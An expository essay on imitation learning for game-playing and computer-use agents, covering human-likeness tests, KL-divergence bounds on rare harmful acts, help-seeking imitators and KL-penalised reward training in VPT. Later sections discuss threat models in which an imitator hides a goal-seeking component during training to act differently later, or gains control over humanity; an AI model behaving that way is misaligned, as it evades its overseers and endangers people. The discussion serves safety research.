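A classifier learns from recordings labeled "person" or "agent" and then labels new ones. If half of the new recordings show people and the classifier is right only half of the time, it can't tell the difference, but a better classifier might. In *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments*, Świechowski and Ślęzak (2025) trained a network to distinguish players from bots in a tactical war game. Its F1 score was 0.92, compared with 0.58 for an earlier classifier that used only numerical features. A researcher with only the earlier classifier might have concluded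 that the bots were fairly human-like.

The game also has to give players enough choices to distinguish people from machines, and Świechowski and Ślęzak point out that tic-tac-toe offers too few. Touchscreen use provides far more evidence. In *Turing Test on Screen*, Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that classifiers could tell unmodified phone-operating agents from people almost perfectly.

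A classifier can also succeed for the wrong reason. When Microsoft researchers recorded people for the Navigation Turing Test, the players had to end each recording by hand, so their characters stood still for the last moments. The researchers cut one to three seconds from the end of the human videos so that a classifier couldn't learn to identify people by this pause.

### Asking human judges

In *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)*, Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues (2021) showed 60 judges pairs of videos of a character running to a goal in a 3D game, controlled by either a person or one of two agents. Both agents had learned from rewards, not imitation. One received its own position and the direction of the goal as numbers, and the other also received a coarse depth image. Each judge saw ten pairs, of which six compared a person with an agent and four compared the two agents.

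The judges correctly identified the person 84 percent of the time when the alternative was the agent with the depth image, and 77 percent of the time when it was the agent without one. Both agents reached their goals reliably, but this did not make them look human.

When the judges compared the two agents directly, 78 percent of one group and 62 percent of the other found the one with the depth image more human-like, even though it was easier to tell from a person. The groups had just watched different agents alongside people, which may have affected their answers. Everyone in a group also saw the same ten pairs, so the results depend heavily on a few videos.

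Devlin and colleagues wanted to replace the human judges with classifiers, which are cheaper. Their best classifiers correctly identified whether a video showed a person or an agent 85 percent of the time, but were poor at predicting which of two agents the judges would find more human-like. A classifier that can detect agents therefore doesn't necessarily measure how human-like they are. Milani, Juliani and colleagues later built an agent that judges couldn't reliably tell from a person, which shows that agents can pass this kind of test when the task is only navigation.

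#### The Minecraft contests

The MineRL BASALT contests use harder Minecraft tasks: finding a cave, making and photographing a waterfall, building a pen and putting animals in it, and building a house that fits into a village. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) provides 3,049 paired comparisons from the 2022 contest. The 65 paid judges had to know Minecraft and pass a short quiz about it. They watched two players attempt the same task from the same starting point, chose the better one, and answered further questions, including which player "seemed more human-like (rather than a bot or computer player)."

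The ratings below combine the judges' choices of the better player. They are on a relative scale, so only the differences matter.

| Player | Rating |
|---|---|
| Two human experts | 2.43 and 2.17 |
| GoUp, hand-written plans with image recognition | 0.73 |
| UniTeam, built on VPT | 0.13 |
| Behavioral cloning baseline | −0.32 |
| Random actions | −1.35 |

UniTeam's agent uses VPT's network to find the moment in the human recordings that most resembles its current situation, then copies what the person did next. Although all its actions come from people, the judges rated it far below people and below an agent with hand-written plans. No agent beat the human experts on any of the additional questions, including the one about human-likeness.

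These answers may reflect skill as much as human-likeness. The instructions told judges to decide who was more successful, and one judge wrote that a player "did nothing and still behaved like a bot." A person who stood around would have looked like a bot to that judge. The two human experts were members of the research team and may have played with more purpose than ordinary players.

#### What the judges compare

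In the robot-hand study, Guo and colleagues asked 19 judges which of two videos showed a person. The judges chose the cloned agent over the person in about 18 of 76 answers (24 percent). This agent completed only 11 percent of its tasks, so the judges may have recognized it by its clumsiness.

The best agent in the study, which also trained for reward, fooled the judges 39 percent of the time. In a second test, it won 71 percent of its comparisons, while people won 74 percent of theirs. Most of the comparisons were with other agents, many of them weak, so the 39 percent figure is the better guide to whether judges can tell the agent from a person.

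Clip length and camera angle also matter. Świechowski and Ślęzak describe a study in which people judged bots more accurately from a third-person view than from a first-person view. Published Minecraft videos usually show a first-person view, so tests that use this view may be easier for an agent to pass.

### How the measures can disagree about one agent

The earlier agent remembers only its latest choice and switches between acting like a builder and acting like a miner. Builders make up 70 percent of the data and choose to dig 20 percent of the time, while miners choose to dig 90 percent of the time.

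| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of human choices predicted correctly | 72%, against a best possible 83% |
| Average digs in 100 choices | 41 for people, 41 for the agent |
| Earth mover's distance between counts of digs | About 29 digs |
| Classifier given 100 choices | Right more than 90% of the time |
| Judge shown two choices in a row | Right 50% of the time |

The human players average 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 90 = 41 digs, the same as the agent, but neither type of player digs 41 times. Ignoring chance variation, making the agent's records match the human ones requires lowering 70 percent of them by 21 digs and raising 30 percent by 49, an average change of 0.7 × 21 + 0.3 × 49 = 29.4 digs. A classifier can label any record with 30 to 70 digs as the agent's, since that range falls between the two types of player.

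No judge, however skilled, can do better than guess from a pair of choices, because the agent produces every pair exactly as often as people do. The difference appears only in longer records, so a researcher could make this agent pass a human-likeness test by choosing a short clip, or fail it by choosing a long one.

A policy can also predict human actions well and still fail at the task. One that matches people's actions in 99.9 percent of frames would score almost perfectly on recordings, but it might rarely survive a long game if some of its mistakes make it fall off a ledge.

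### Why similarity on average says little about rare acts

A study of the cooperative card game Hanabi shows how agreement in common situations can hide a difference in rare ones. Players can't see their own cards and rely on hints from their partners. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) calculates how often each card played would fail if hints had only their literal meaning. People fail less often than that because partners share conventions about what a hint implies.

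People and the most advanced trained agents behaved similarly in most common situations. They differed most when a hint about one card meant the player should play another. Such cases made up about 4 percent of human plays. With color hints, people's failure rate was 61 percentage points below the literal prediction, while the agents' was only 14 points below.

Four percent is still frequent enough to measure. But an agent could imitate people perfectly except that it burns down another player's house in one episode out of 1,000, which no person would do. Its average on any yes-or-no statistic would differ from people's by at most 0.1 percentage points. Even an ideal classifier, given one episode at a time from an equal mix of human and agent episodes, would be right only 50.05 percent of the time.

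Watching the agent for the act itself is more direct, but it takes many episodes. If the act has probability p in each episode, independently, the chance of seeing none in 1,000 episodes is (1 − p)^1000. The 95 percent upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003.

If an event never occurs in n episodes, its true rate could still be as high as roughly 3/n. An agent that sets no fires in 1,000 episodes could therefore still set them in about 0.3 percent of episodes, or 3,000 in a million. If a certain act had never occurred in VPT's 2,500 one-hour test games, its rate could still be as high as 0.12 percent per hour. To show that a rate is below one in a million, researchers would need about three million episodes without the event.

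The same limit applies to the human behavior used as the standard for boundedness. If the recordings show people in a situation only 200 times and nobody lights a fire, people could still light one 1.5 percent of the time. Researchers would also have to decide in advance which acts count and which situations are similar enough to group together.

Ordinary episodes are an inefficient way to run such a test. If the agent has a chance to burn down a house in only one episode out of 1,000, then 1,000 episodes give researchers about one chance to see whether it does. A better test would start the agent many times in situations where the act is possible, including ones that its own mistakes lead to, and start new human players in the same situations. For an act that takes a single step, researchers could read its probability from the policy's output instead of waiting for it to happen. They would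 still need long runs to test for acts that take many steps, and someone would have to review unusual episodes for harmful acts that nobody had thought to list.

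## Whether imitation keeps an agent within human bounds

An agent that imitates its demonstrators closely enough will almost never do things they almost never do. Some AI safety researchers have considered imitation for this reason. In *Imitation-based agent*, Yudkowsky (2016) describes a program that always outputs its best match to what a reference human would do. He suggests that it might avoid harmful goal-seeking that the human would clearly not engage in, and credits the idea to Paul Christiano. In *Against mimicry*, an Arbital essay, Christiano writes that the main advantage of such a "copycat" is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do," but he concludes that the approach has a serious flaw.

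### How much a small imitation error allows

Let B be any event that could happen during an episode, such as the agent burning down another player's house. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality limits its probability:

P(B with the agent) ≤ P(B with people) + √(D/2),

where D is the KL divergence between people and the agent over the whole episode, in either order. This divergence is the expected sum of the divergences at each step, as Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) note in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*. For D(people‖agent), each step's divergence is the policy's excess loss, meaning its cloning loss above the lowest value that any policy could reach.

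Ten minutes of Minecraft at 20 frames a second contain 12,000 frames. If the excess loss is 0.00001 nats per frame (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural), D is 0.12 and the probability of B can rise by at most √0.06, or about 0.24. If the excess loss is 0.001 nats per frame, D is 12 and the bound is √6, or about 2.4, which doesn't limit the rise because no probability can exceed 1.

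The expected sum is taken over histories that people produced, so the limit already allows for an agent that drifts into unfamiliar situations. But it assumes that people had no hidden information about what would happen next, such as where the prize was in the two-box example.

For an event that people never cause, D(people‖agent) gives a tighter limit on the agent's probability of causing it, 1 − e^(−D), which is 0.11 in the first case and 0.999994 in the second. An agent can reach the limit in each case. Suppose it imitates people perfectly except that it sets a fire with probability 0.00001 at each frame. Its excess loss is 0.00001, and it sets a fire in 11 percent of ten-minute games. With a probability of 0.001 per frame, it sets one in almost every game.

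Nobody knows the exact excess loss of a real policy, because nobody knows how unpredictable people are. But we can estimate it roughly from the power law that Yue and colleagues fitted to their game-playing policy. For 7,000 hours of play, or about 500 million frames, the law predicts a keyboard perplexity of 1.129, compared with 1.111 for unlimited data. The difference is ln(1.129/1.111) = 0.016 nats per prediction, which is 16 times the excess loss that made the limit useless. If the power law held indefinitely, reducing the excess to 0.00001 nats would take about 50 trillion times as much data. Most of the error probably comes from harmless differences in timing, but the loss doesn't show how much comes from dangerous acts.

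If D(agent‖people) is finite, the agent never does anything that people never do, but cloning lowers D(people‖agent), which doesn't guarantee this. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues explain that an imitator following Bayes' rule in a new situation must give some probability to acts the demonstrator would never choose, because it lacks the data to rule them out.

### An imitator that asks for help

The help-seeking imitator that Cohen and Hutter designed with Neel Nanda limits D(agent‖people). It starts with a weighted list of candidate models of the demonstrator. Whenever the demonstrator acts, Bayes' rule shifts weight toward the models that gave his action a high probability. The imitator then ranks the models by weight and considers only those whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it.

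For each action, the imitator uses the lowest probability that any leading model gives. If the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability of asking the demonstrator to act. At the half-cut trunk, one model might give 0.99 to holding the button and 0.01 to releasing it, while another gives 0.90 and 0.10. The imitator then holds the button with probability 0.90, releases it with probability 0.01, and asks the demonstrator to act with probability 0.09.

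As long as the true model is among the leading ones, the imitator's own probability for an action can't exceed the demonstrator's, so if the demonstrator would never set a fire, the imitator won't either. The probability that the true model stays among the leading ones forever is at least 1 − α/w, where w is its starting weight. If it does, D(agent‖people) over t steps grows no faster than t^(2/3), so the average per step falls toward zero. Requests for help also become rarer, though they may never stop completely.

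Cohen and Hutter illustrate the method with a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. She makes four yes-or-no choices for each recommendation, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. The imitator considers 531,441 models of her habits. A client quits once there is strong enough evidence that someone is choosing by the wrong habits. One who always wants a Michelin star quits the first time he doesn't get one. In 20 runs of about 12,000 recommendations each, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times, and no client quit.

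The theorems guarantee far less than this. If all the models start with equal weight, the proven limit on the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking for help is about 2 × 10^50. Another theorem covers events that are rare but possible with the demonstrator. In this example, it gives a limit below 1 only if the demonstrator's probability of causing the event is below about e^(−6 × 10^19). This is partly because each request for help gives the demonstrator another chance to take an unlikely action, and these chances add up over many steps.

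The guarantees also require the true model to be on the list, which Cohen and Hutter admit is often unrealistic for a human demonstrator. Developers have to set α well below the true model's starting weight, which they don't know. Someone has to be available to answer for as long as the agent runs. In Minecraft, that person would have a twentieth of a second to choose each action unless the game paused. As with DAgger, web video alone can't supply these answers. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues add that the exact method takes too much computation to use in practice.

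In a discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen's 2021 post about the method, Christiano described a case in which the imitator must ask very often. On each decision, a different model disagrees with all the others. That model is usually wrong, but on one decision it is the true model and all the others would cause a catastrophe. The imitator can't tell which decision that is, so with a million equally weighted models it may have to ask a million times. Cohen called such a case "pretty preposterous" in the real world. He expects large groups of wrong models to fail together, at least at first. If every answer eliminated half of them, about 20 questions would be enough. In that case, how often the imitator must ask depends on how much starting weight the harmful models have compared with the true one, which nobody has measured for a neural network.

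### When the agent can't do what people do

Christiano's objection in *Against mimicry* concerns agents that lack some human abilities. Suppose a person stacks blocks in three seconds 95 percent of the time and knocks them over the other 5 percent. A robot needs ten seconds to stack them, but it can knock them over just as the person does. By many natural measures, the robot's best imitation of the person is to knock the blocks over every time.

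D(robot‖person) is ln(1/0.05) = 3.0 if the robot always fails, and infinite if it ever stacks the blocks slowly, because the person never does that. D(person‖robot) is infinite whatever the robot does, because the robot can't stack the blocks in three seconds. A robot that always fails is bounded but useless. A developer would prefer one that stacks the blocks slowly, even though no demonstrator did.

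Christiano proposes a partial solution in *Mimicry and meeting halfway*. The person deliberately performs the task in a way the machine can copy, while a second program tries to tell the two apart. In the block example, the person would slow down. But this works only for tasks that both can do in the same way. If the person can only walk and the machine can only crawl, the machine doesn't learn to move at all. People who upload videos also can't adapt their play to an agent they know nothing about.

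VPT's policy made far fewer crafting tables than the paid human players did, so it may well have lacked some of their abilities. Some of the differences between its play and human play could be clumsy mistakes and others reasonable alternatives, and a single divergence score doesn't distinguish between them.

### Whether a good imitator would pursue goals

People plan, so a network may have to learn something like planning to predict what they do. Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, worries that the network might learn a slightly wrong version. For example, a person may plan only a limited time ahead, but the network may learn to plan without that limit. Such a planner might seek resources or control because these help with almost any goal. Krueger also says that mistakes in the imitation may be relatively harmless, and that he is unsure how much the problem matters.

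Cohen replied in the comments on his post, *Just Imitate Humans?* (2019), that if people were unlimited planners, their recorded behavior would include attempts to take over the world. It doesn't, so a good predictor should quickly reject that explanation. Krueger called this "a very good argument" but pointed out that neural networks often seem to learn a general rule first and the exceptions later. A network might therefore go through a stage in which it plans without human limits.

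That stage is less of a concern for a policy cloned from video, because the policy doesn't act until training ends. A harder problem is that the recordings distinguish the two kinds of planner only in situations where the two would act differently. If an unlimited planner would depart from human behavior only when given an opportunity that no demonstrator had, the training data contain no evidence against it.

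Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that a predictor is unlikely to learn a model in which people act like people in most situations and like perfect planners in a few, because it has to explain the whole dataset. They also respond to Yudkowsky's argument that any program able to simulate human planning must contain the ability to plan. They say that a component can work out which emails to send to get computers built without sending them. In a computer-use agent, however, the network's output controls a real keyboard, so this reply depends on whether training has kept that output close to what people would type.

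Another concern is that a component with its own goal might imitate people during training so that it could act differently later. Cohen and Hutter think training would tend to remove such a component, because a different part of the network would predict human behavior and the goal-seeking part would only approve the predictions, which adds nothing useful. They don't consider this argument conclusive, partly because it depends on the network's design.

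### Harm that people do, and power that nobody has had

An agent that imitates people perfectly also copies the harm they do. Baker and colleagues did not expect VPT's models to cause direct harm, but they warned that later versions could have the problems of other systems trained on internet data, "such as emulating inappropriate behavior." Developers can remove footage of such behavior if they can find it.

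Cohen and Hutter's claim is only about extinction. They argue that no person has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people would accept human extinction if they had such control, so an agent that gained control and accepted extinction would be an extremely poor imitation of a person. In an online discussion of the paper, a commenter named Geoffrey objected that some extremists want mass death. Someone replied that such groups are unlikely to train the most powerful models, but that leaves open what a model trained on everyone's behavior would copy from them.

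Another commenter, Matthew, agreed that imitation is probably safe but rejected the reason. He argued that people have never taken total control because they couldn't, and that there is no data on what they would do if they could. This is a problem for any claim that an agent is bounded, because the claim depends on what demonstrators would do in the same situation. If the agent has access or abilities that no demonstrator had, the recordings don't show what demonstrators would do with them.

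### Many fast copies

In *Just Imitate Humans?*, Cohen suggested recording a group of people at a computer, learning to imitate them, and running many fast copies. He hoped the copies could prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI. But speed and numbers also multiply the effects of ordinary human behavior. Suppose players wreck a building once every 10,000 hours on average. Someone who plays 1,000 hours a year does it about once a decade, while a million perfect imitators running day and night do it 876,000 times a year.

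The limit on rare events also weakens as more copies of the agent run. At an excess loss of 0.00001 nats per frame, D is 0.12 for one ten-minute game. For 100 separate games it is 12, which is too large to usefully limit the chance that at least one agent sets a fire. A single agent that plays 100 times as fast has the same problem, because it goes through as many frames in ten minutes as the 100 games combined.

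Some harms arise only when many copies of an agent act at once. One person who writes to a small office for a refund does no damage, but a million copies writing on the same day could shut it down. Each copy does something normal for a person, and the recordings contain no example of the combined result. The help-seeking imitator might not ask for help here either, because its models could all rate sending the letter as normal.

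### Whether imitation alone can compete

Even if imitation is safe, developers may not be satisfied with it. A commenter on Cohen's 2019 post argued that dangerous agents might be built first, because an imitator has to reproduce human quirks and values in detail, while a reward-seeking agent can ignore whatever doesn't help with its task. Cohen agreed that reward training needs much less data for tasks such as chess, but argued that an agent capable of taking over the world would also need a good model of how people think strategically. VPT fits the commenter's argument, since it needed reward training to make a diamond pickaxe.

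Imitation may also fail to reproduce the way people learn over months. Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, argues that a network whose weights no longer change can't imitate this kind of learning. He imagines a language model trained on text without linear algebra and then given linear algebra textbooks to read. He predicts it could not build on those ideas however many notes it wrote, because it would not understand the notes. A commenter thinks a model could learn to write notes it can use, especially with reinforcement learning. Byrnes says nobody has done the experiment.

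Standard Intelligence expects its FDM models to exceed human performance on general computer tasks. In *A Brief Fundraising Update*, the company also says it wants to build models that explore and acquire skills in new environments. It believes that current alignment techniques are "insufficient to predictably and safely steer" a model that learns as well as a person, and it is studying small versions of the problem. Cohen and Hutter suggest that regulators treat imitation learners differently from agents that plan over the long term. A behavior prior would no longer qualify for that treatment once its developer trained it to seek long-term reward.

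## Reinforcement learning with a penalty for leaving the human prior

Developers who want an agent to do more than imitate can start from a behavior prior and train it further to maximize reward, usually with a KL penalty for moving away from the prior. Developers of language models do the same, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training.

### How reward and prior combine

Write π₀ for the prior, π for the agent's policy, r(a) for the reward that behavior a earns, and β for the weight of the penalty. In the standard form, training maximizes

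Σ π(a) r(a) − β D(π‖π₀).

The best policy multiplies each prior probability by an exponential of the reward:

π*(a) = π₀(a) e^(r(a)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, solve the formula for r(a) and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes

β ln Z − β D(π‖π*).

The first term doesn't depend on the agent's policy, and the second is best when π equals π*. Reward training with this penalty therefore minimizes a KL divergence, as cloning does, but toward a different target. *Pre-training and RL as minimizing KL* (2025) recommends viewing both kinds of training this way.

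Suppose people do something with probability 0.001, and it earns one unit more reward than anything else they do. At a penalty weight of 0.1, the formula multiplies its probability by e^10, or about 22,000, relative to the alternatives. The new probability is 22.0/(22.0 + 0.999), or about 96 percent. At a weight of 1, it is 0.3 percent. The penalty therefore doesn't keep rare human behavior rare if the reward is large compared with the weight. However, a behavior with a prior probability of exactly zero stays at zero whatever its reward.

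The reward determines which human habits the agent keeps. Suppose 3 percent of human games end in success after a slow search with many glances around, 1 percent end in success after a quick search, and the rest fail. If every success earns the same reward, the agent succeeds slowly three times as often as quickly, as people do. If the penalty weight is also very small, the agent plays as people do in the games they win. But if a quick success earns 0.2 units more than a slow one, then at a penalty weight of 0.1 the odds of a quick success relative to a slow one rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and the agent succeeds quickly about 2.5 times as often as slowly.

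Reward also changes whose behavior the agent imitates. In the earlier example, builders made up 70 percent of the data and miners 30 percent. If playing like a miner earns half a unit more reward, then at a penalty weight of 0.2 the agent plays like a miner 84 percent of the time. Schmidt and Jiang expect a similar effect for latent-action policies trained on web data, where reward training could shift the policy toward demonstrators whose skills and goals best fit the reward.

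In a long game, the formula applies at each step, with r(a) replaced by the total reward the agent can expect after action a, minus the penalties it will incur later.

### VPT's diamond-pickaxe experiment

Baker and colleagues trained VPT's policy to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes of starting a new world. To save computing power, they used the version with 248 million weights. In about six days, it played roughly 1.4 million games of 12,000 frames each, or 27 years of continuous play. That is more than three times the total length of the web videos used for cloning.

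The agent earned a reward for each item a player would need on the way, up to a set quantity of each. The total reward for each item depended on how late in the game players usually get it.

| Stage | Items | Reward for the full quantity of each item |
|---|---|---|
| Wood and stone | Logs, planks, sticks, crafting table, wooden pickaxe, cobblestone, stone pickaxe, furnace | 1 |
| Coal | Coal, torches | 2 |
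| Iron | Iron ore, iron ingots, iron pickaxe | 4 |
| Diamond | Three diamonds, diamond pickaxe | 8 |

For example, each of the first 20 planks earned a reward of 1/20, so the agent couldn't keep collecting reward by making more planks. Only diamonds and diamond pickaxes were rewarded without limit. The full reward for everything up to the iron pickaxe was 24.

The researchers compared four ways of training:

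| Starting network | Penalty | What the agent learned to get |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | None, but a bonus for varied actions | Occasional sticks from breaking leaves |
| Main VPT prior | Yes | Everything up to iron ore and furnaces |
| Prior fine-tuned on early-game videos | Yes | Every item, including the diamond pickaxe |
| Prior fine-tuned on early-game videos | None | Logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables |

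The agent that started from the main prior reached a reward of about 13, and the one that started from the early-game model reached 25. The first agent built furnaces but never learned to smelt iron in them. Baker and colleagues think the prior gave smelting too low a probability even when the agent had the materials. Reward training can only reinforce what the agent tries, so a behavior that people showed in the videos helps little if the prior almost never produces it.

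The best agent trained with rewards made an iron pickaxe in over 80 percent of games, compared with 57 percent for paid players who had been asked to make a diamond pickaxe. It found diamonds in almost 20 percent of games, compared with 15 percent for the players. But it made the diamond pickaxe in only 2.5 percent of games, compared with 12 percent for the players. The players made the pickaxe in about four in five of the games where they found diamonds, and the agent did so in about one in eight.

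The players may also have had less reason to hurry. According to the instructions published with their code, Baker and colleagues gave the players 20 minutes, not counting time in menus, and asked them not to search for villages as a source of diamonds.

Each of these results comes from a single training run, and the run without the penalty also differed in other ways. At the usual learning rate, that agent didn't even learn to collect logs, so Baker and colleagues tried five learning rates and reported the best, which was about a seventh of the usual one. They suspect the penalty allows faster learning because it prevents large, damaging changes early on. In the other runs from a prior, the penalty also replaced the usual bonus for varied actions, so removing the penalty left the agent with neither. The agent's progress stopped after 100,000 games, which fits their explanation that it had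 forgotten later skills, but slower learning and less exploration may also have contributed.

### What the penalty was meant to protect

Baker and colleagues added the penalty to protect skills that the agent wasn't yet using. The prior had trained on videos of people smelting iron, so the agent might have some ability to smelt it once it had a furnace, ore and fuel. Without the penalty, training the agent to chop trees could destroy that ability before it earned a reward.

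The penalty also guided exploration. Players often take more than 10,000 actions to find a diamond after making an iron pickaxe. VPT's training discounted future reward by 0.1 percent per frame, so a reward 10,000 frames away counted for about 0.005 percent of its value (0.999^10,000) and gave the agent almost no guidance. Baker and colleagues wanted the agent to act like the prior whenever all actions seemed equally good, since human-like play is much more likely than random keypresses to lead somewhere new.

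They did not intend the agent to stay close to human behavior. With a high weight on the penalty, it couldn't improve its reward properly, and with a low weight it forgot its skills. They therefore started at 0.2 and multiplied the weight by 0.9995 after each round of training. After about 4,000 rounds, it had fallen to

0.2 × 0.9995^4000 = 0.027.

This schedule was meant to let the agent eventually maximize its reward "regardless of how different its behavior has to be" from the prior's.

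VPT lowered the weight on a schedule, regardless of how far the agent had moved from its starting point. In early work on language models, Ziegler and colleagues (2019) instead chose a target for the KL divergence and adjusted the weight to reach it, as Lambert describes. Each update raised the weight by up to 2 percent if the model was too far from its starting point, or lowered it by up to 2 percent if it was too close.

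#### The order of the divergence

VPT's penalty also reverses the standard order of the two policies. The paper defines it as ρ D(prior‖agent), where ρ is the weight, so it averages over the prior's actions. It therefore penalizes the agent heavily for dropping human actions and comparatively little for adding new ones.

Suppose people press a certain key in 10 percent of frames and the agent presses it in one frame out of a million. D(prior‖agent) is then 1.06. If people press it in one frame out of a million and the agent presses it in 10 percent, D(prior‖agent) is only 0.105. D(agent‖prior) is 0.105 in the first case and 1.06 in the second.

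The best policy also has a different form. With VPT's order, it is

π(a) = ρ π₀(a) / (λ − r(a)),

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The table shows what happens to the behavior from the earlier example, which people do one time in a thousand and which earns one unit more than the alternatives.

| Weight of the penalty | Probability with D(agent‖prior) | Probability with D(prior‖agent) |
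|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 3% |
| 0.2 | 13% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 96% | 90% |
| 0.027 | Almost 100% | 97% |

At a weight of 0.2, the behavior stays fairly rare under the standard penalty but becomes dominant under VPT's. At lower weights, VPT's order preserves more of what people usually do. At 0.027, the agent still does the usual things about 3 percent of the time with VPT's order, but almost never with the standard order.

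The difference matters most for actions people never take. If such an action earns one more unit of reward than anything people do, the standard penalty keeps its probability at zero. With VPT's order and a weight of 0.2, the best policy takes it 80 percent of the time. A neural network rarely gives an action a probability of exactly zero, but the contrast is similar for very small probabilities. VPT's penalty was therefore better suited to protecting skills than to restricting the agent to actions people take.

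These examples involve a single choice and an arbitrary unit of reward. VPT scales rewards and losses differently in training, so the percentages don't describe the real agent.

Readers can't confirm from OpenAI's released code which order the experiment used. The guide that Baker and colleagues published with it covers running the agents, running the labeler and fine-tuning by cloning, but not reward training. MineStudio, a separate toolkit for Minecraft agents from the group CraftJarvis, uses the standard order. Its divergence function, in *Source code for minestudio.utils.vpt_lib.action_head*, computes D(Q‖P) when given Q and then P, and its reward-training program passes the agent's policy first and the prior second. The program also contains a disabled line with VPT's order, and both lines end with the comment "TODO: kl(p, q) or kl(q, p) ?" Developers who reuse such code could easily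 get a penalty with a different effect from the one they intended.

#### What a falling weight does to small habits

Suppose a player sometimes stops for a second to look at the view. With VPT's discount, this 20-frame delay lowers the value of all later rewards by about 2 percent. If the agent expects rewards worth two units soon, pausing lowers their value by about 0.04 units.

Under the standard form, a weight of 0.2 leaves the glance with 82 percent of its prior probability, and a weight of 0.027 leaves it with 23 percent. With VPT's order, the figures are 83 and 41 percent. The reward function has no term for glances, but because of the discount, every delay slightly reduces the return, and this reduction affects the policy more as the weight falls.

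### How reward training causes forgetting

Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, explain why unused skills disappear. At first, an agent mostly visits the early part of a task. Training to do better there changes weights that also control its later play, so the skills it needs later can deteriorate before it has a chance to use them.

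In one of their tests, a simulated robot arm had to hammer in a nail, push an object to a new place, pull a bolt out of a wall and then push an object around a wall. The starting policy could already do the last two stages. Ordinary reward training destroyed those skills while the arm learned the first two stages, and the result was almost the same as training from scratch. The researchers then added a loss that kept the network's outputs close to the starting policy's on stored examples from the last two stages. With this loss, the arm completed all four stages in 80 percent of attempts.

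When ordinary training eventually relearned a lost stage, the network still gave the starting policy's actions a lower probability than before training, because it now did the task differently. A policy cloned from people could likewise regain its success rate without returning to the human way of playing, and a test that measures only success would not detect the change.

Wołczyk and colleagues also tested a penalty like VPT's, with the two policies in the same order, in the dungeon game NetHack. The starting policy, a clone of the hand-written bot AutoAscend, scored about 5,000 points. Reward training without the penalty made it worse, and it never recovered. With the penalty, it scored over 10,000.

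The clone had rarely left the first level of the dungeon, although AutoAscend, the bot it imitated, went much deeper. After reward training with the penalty, the agent's exploration of the levels looked more like the bot's. Reward training can therefore make a cloned agent behave more like its demonstrator, at least in where it goes. AutoAscend is a program, so the experiment doesn't show whether an agent imitating humans would likewise keep their habits.

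This penalty protects behavior only in situations that the agent visits during training. In NetHack, the agent with the penalty had trouble keeping its ability to solve Sokoban, a puzzle that it doesn't reach early in training and that gives no immediate reward. Training on stored examples of the bot's play worked better because the agent kept practicing the puzzle. Developers of a system like VPT could similarly keep cloning the labeled human videos during reward training, which would protect human behavior in situations the agent seldom reaches.

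The penalty failed completely in the robot task and the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The starting policies had never trained on the early stages of those tasks, and the penalty held the agents to useless behavior there. Wołczyk and colleagues note that, more generally, a weak starting policy can prevent improvement, and developers may not know in which situations to preserve it.

#### When forgetting is small

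Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found much less forgetting, even without a KL penalty. They trained a language model on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, and a robot policy to pick up a can in simulation. Reinforcement learning left the models' performance on other tasks nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning to a similar level on the new task reduced it considerably.

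The amount of forgetting depended mainly on D(original‖trained), measured on the new task. In a small experiment with digit images, a curve based on this distance explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting, regardless of training method. For the language models, it explained 71 percent.

The digit experiment also suggests why reward training moves a model less. The task was to classify digits as even or odd, and any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image. Suppose that, given a 4, the original network answers "4" with probability 0.6, "2" with probability 0.1, and an odd digit otherwise. Of the policies that are always correct, the closest to the original still answers "4" six times as often as "2", and its divergence from the original, D(trained‖original), is ln(1/0.7) = 0.36. Labels that all say "2" are also correct, but supervised training on them leads to a divergence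 of ln(1/0.1) = 2.3. Reward training samples the network's own answers and reinforces the correct ones, so it tends to find a solution near the original. When Shenfeld and colleagues chose labels that gave the closest correct solution, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reward training.

These results seem to conflict with VPT's failure without a penalty, possibly because the tasks differed. VPT's agent had to keep skills for the later stages of long games while practicing only the early stages, whereas the language models in *RL's Razor* answered questions and received a single reward for a correct result. The robot experiment was closer to VPT's setting, but it covered only one new task. Shenfeld and colleagues also measured forgetting by scores on other tasks, which would not detect a change in a model's manner that left those scores the same.

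### Human-likeness after reward training

VPT's reward-trained agent showed some signs of playing differently from people. Baker and colleagues had expected torches to be useful because they improve visibility and keep enemies from appearing, but the agent rarely placed them. It was rewarded for getting torches, whether or not it used them. The researchers had also expected it to burn coal when smelting, which it rarely did, and it seldom gathered the spare logs they had rewarded. But it learned some techniques that skilled players might use, such as returning to a crafting table it had placed earlier and burning old wooden pickaxes as fuel.

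These observations don't show how far the agent had moved from human play. Baker and colleagues based the rewards on their own idea of what a player would find useful, and they don't compare the agent's use of torches and coal with that of players or the prior. In the notes on the released models, they call the reward-trained agents "less general" than the cloned ones, which suggests a narrower range of behavior but doesn't measure it.

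AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, is an earlier example of the same kind of training, and the VPT paper cites it for the penalty. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) first trained the program to imitate human games, then trained it for reward while penalizing departures from the imitation policy. It reached the game's Grandmaster level, far above most players, so a penalty for leaving the human prior doesn't limit an agent to ordinary human skill.

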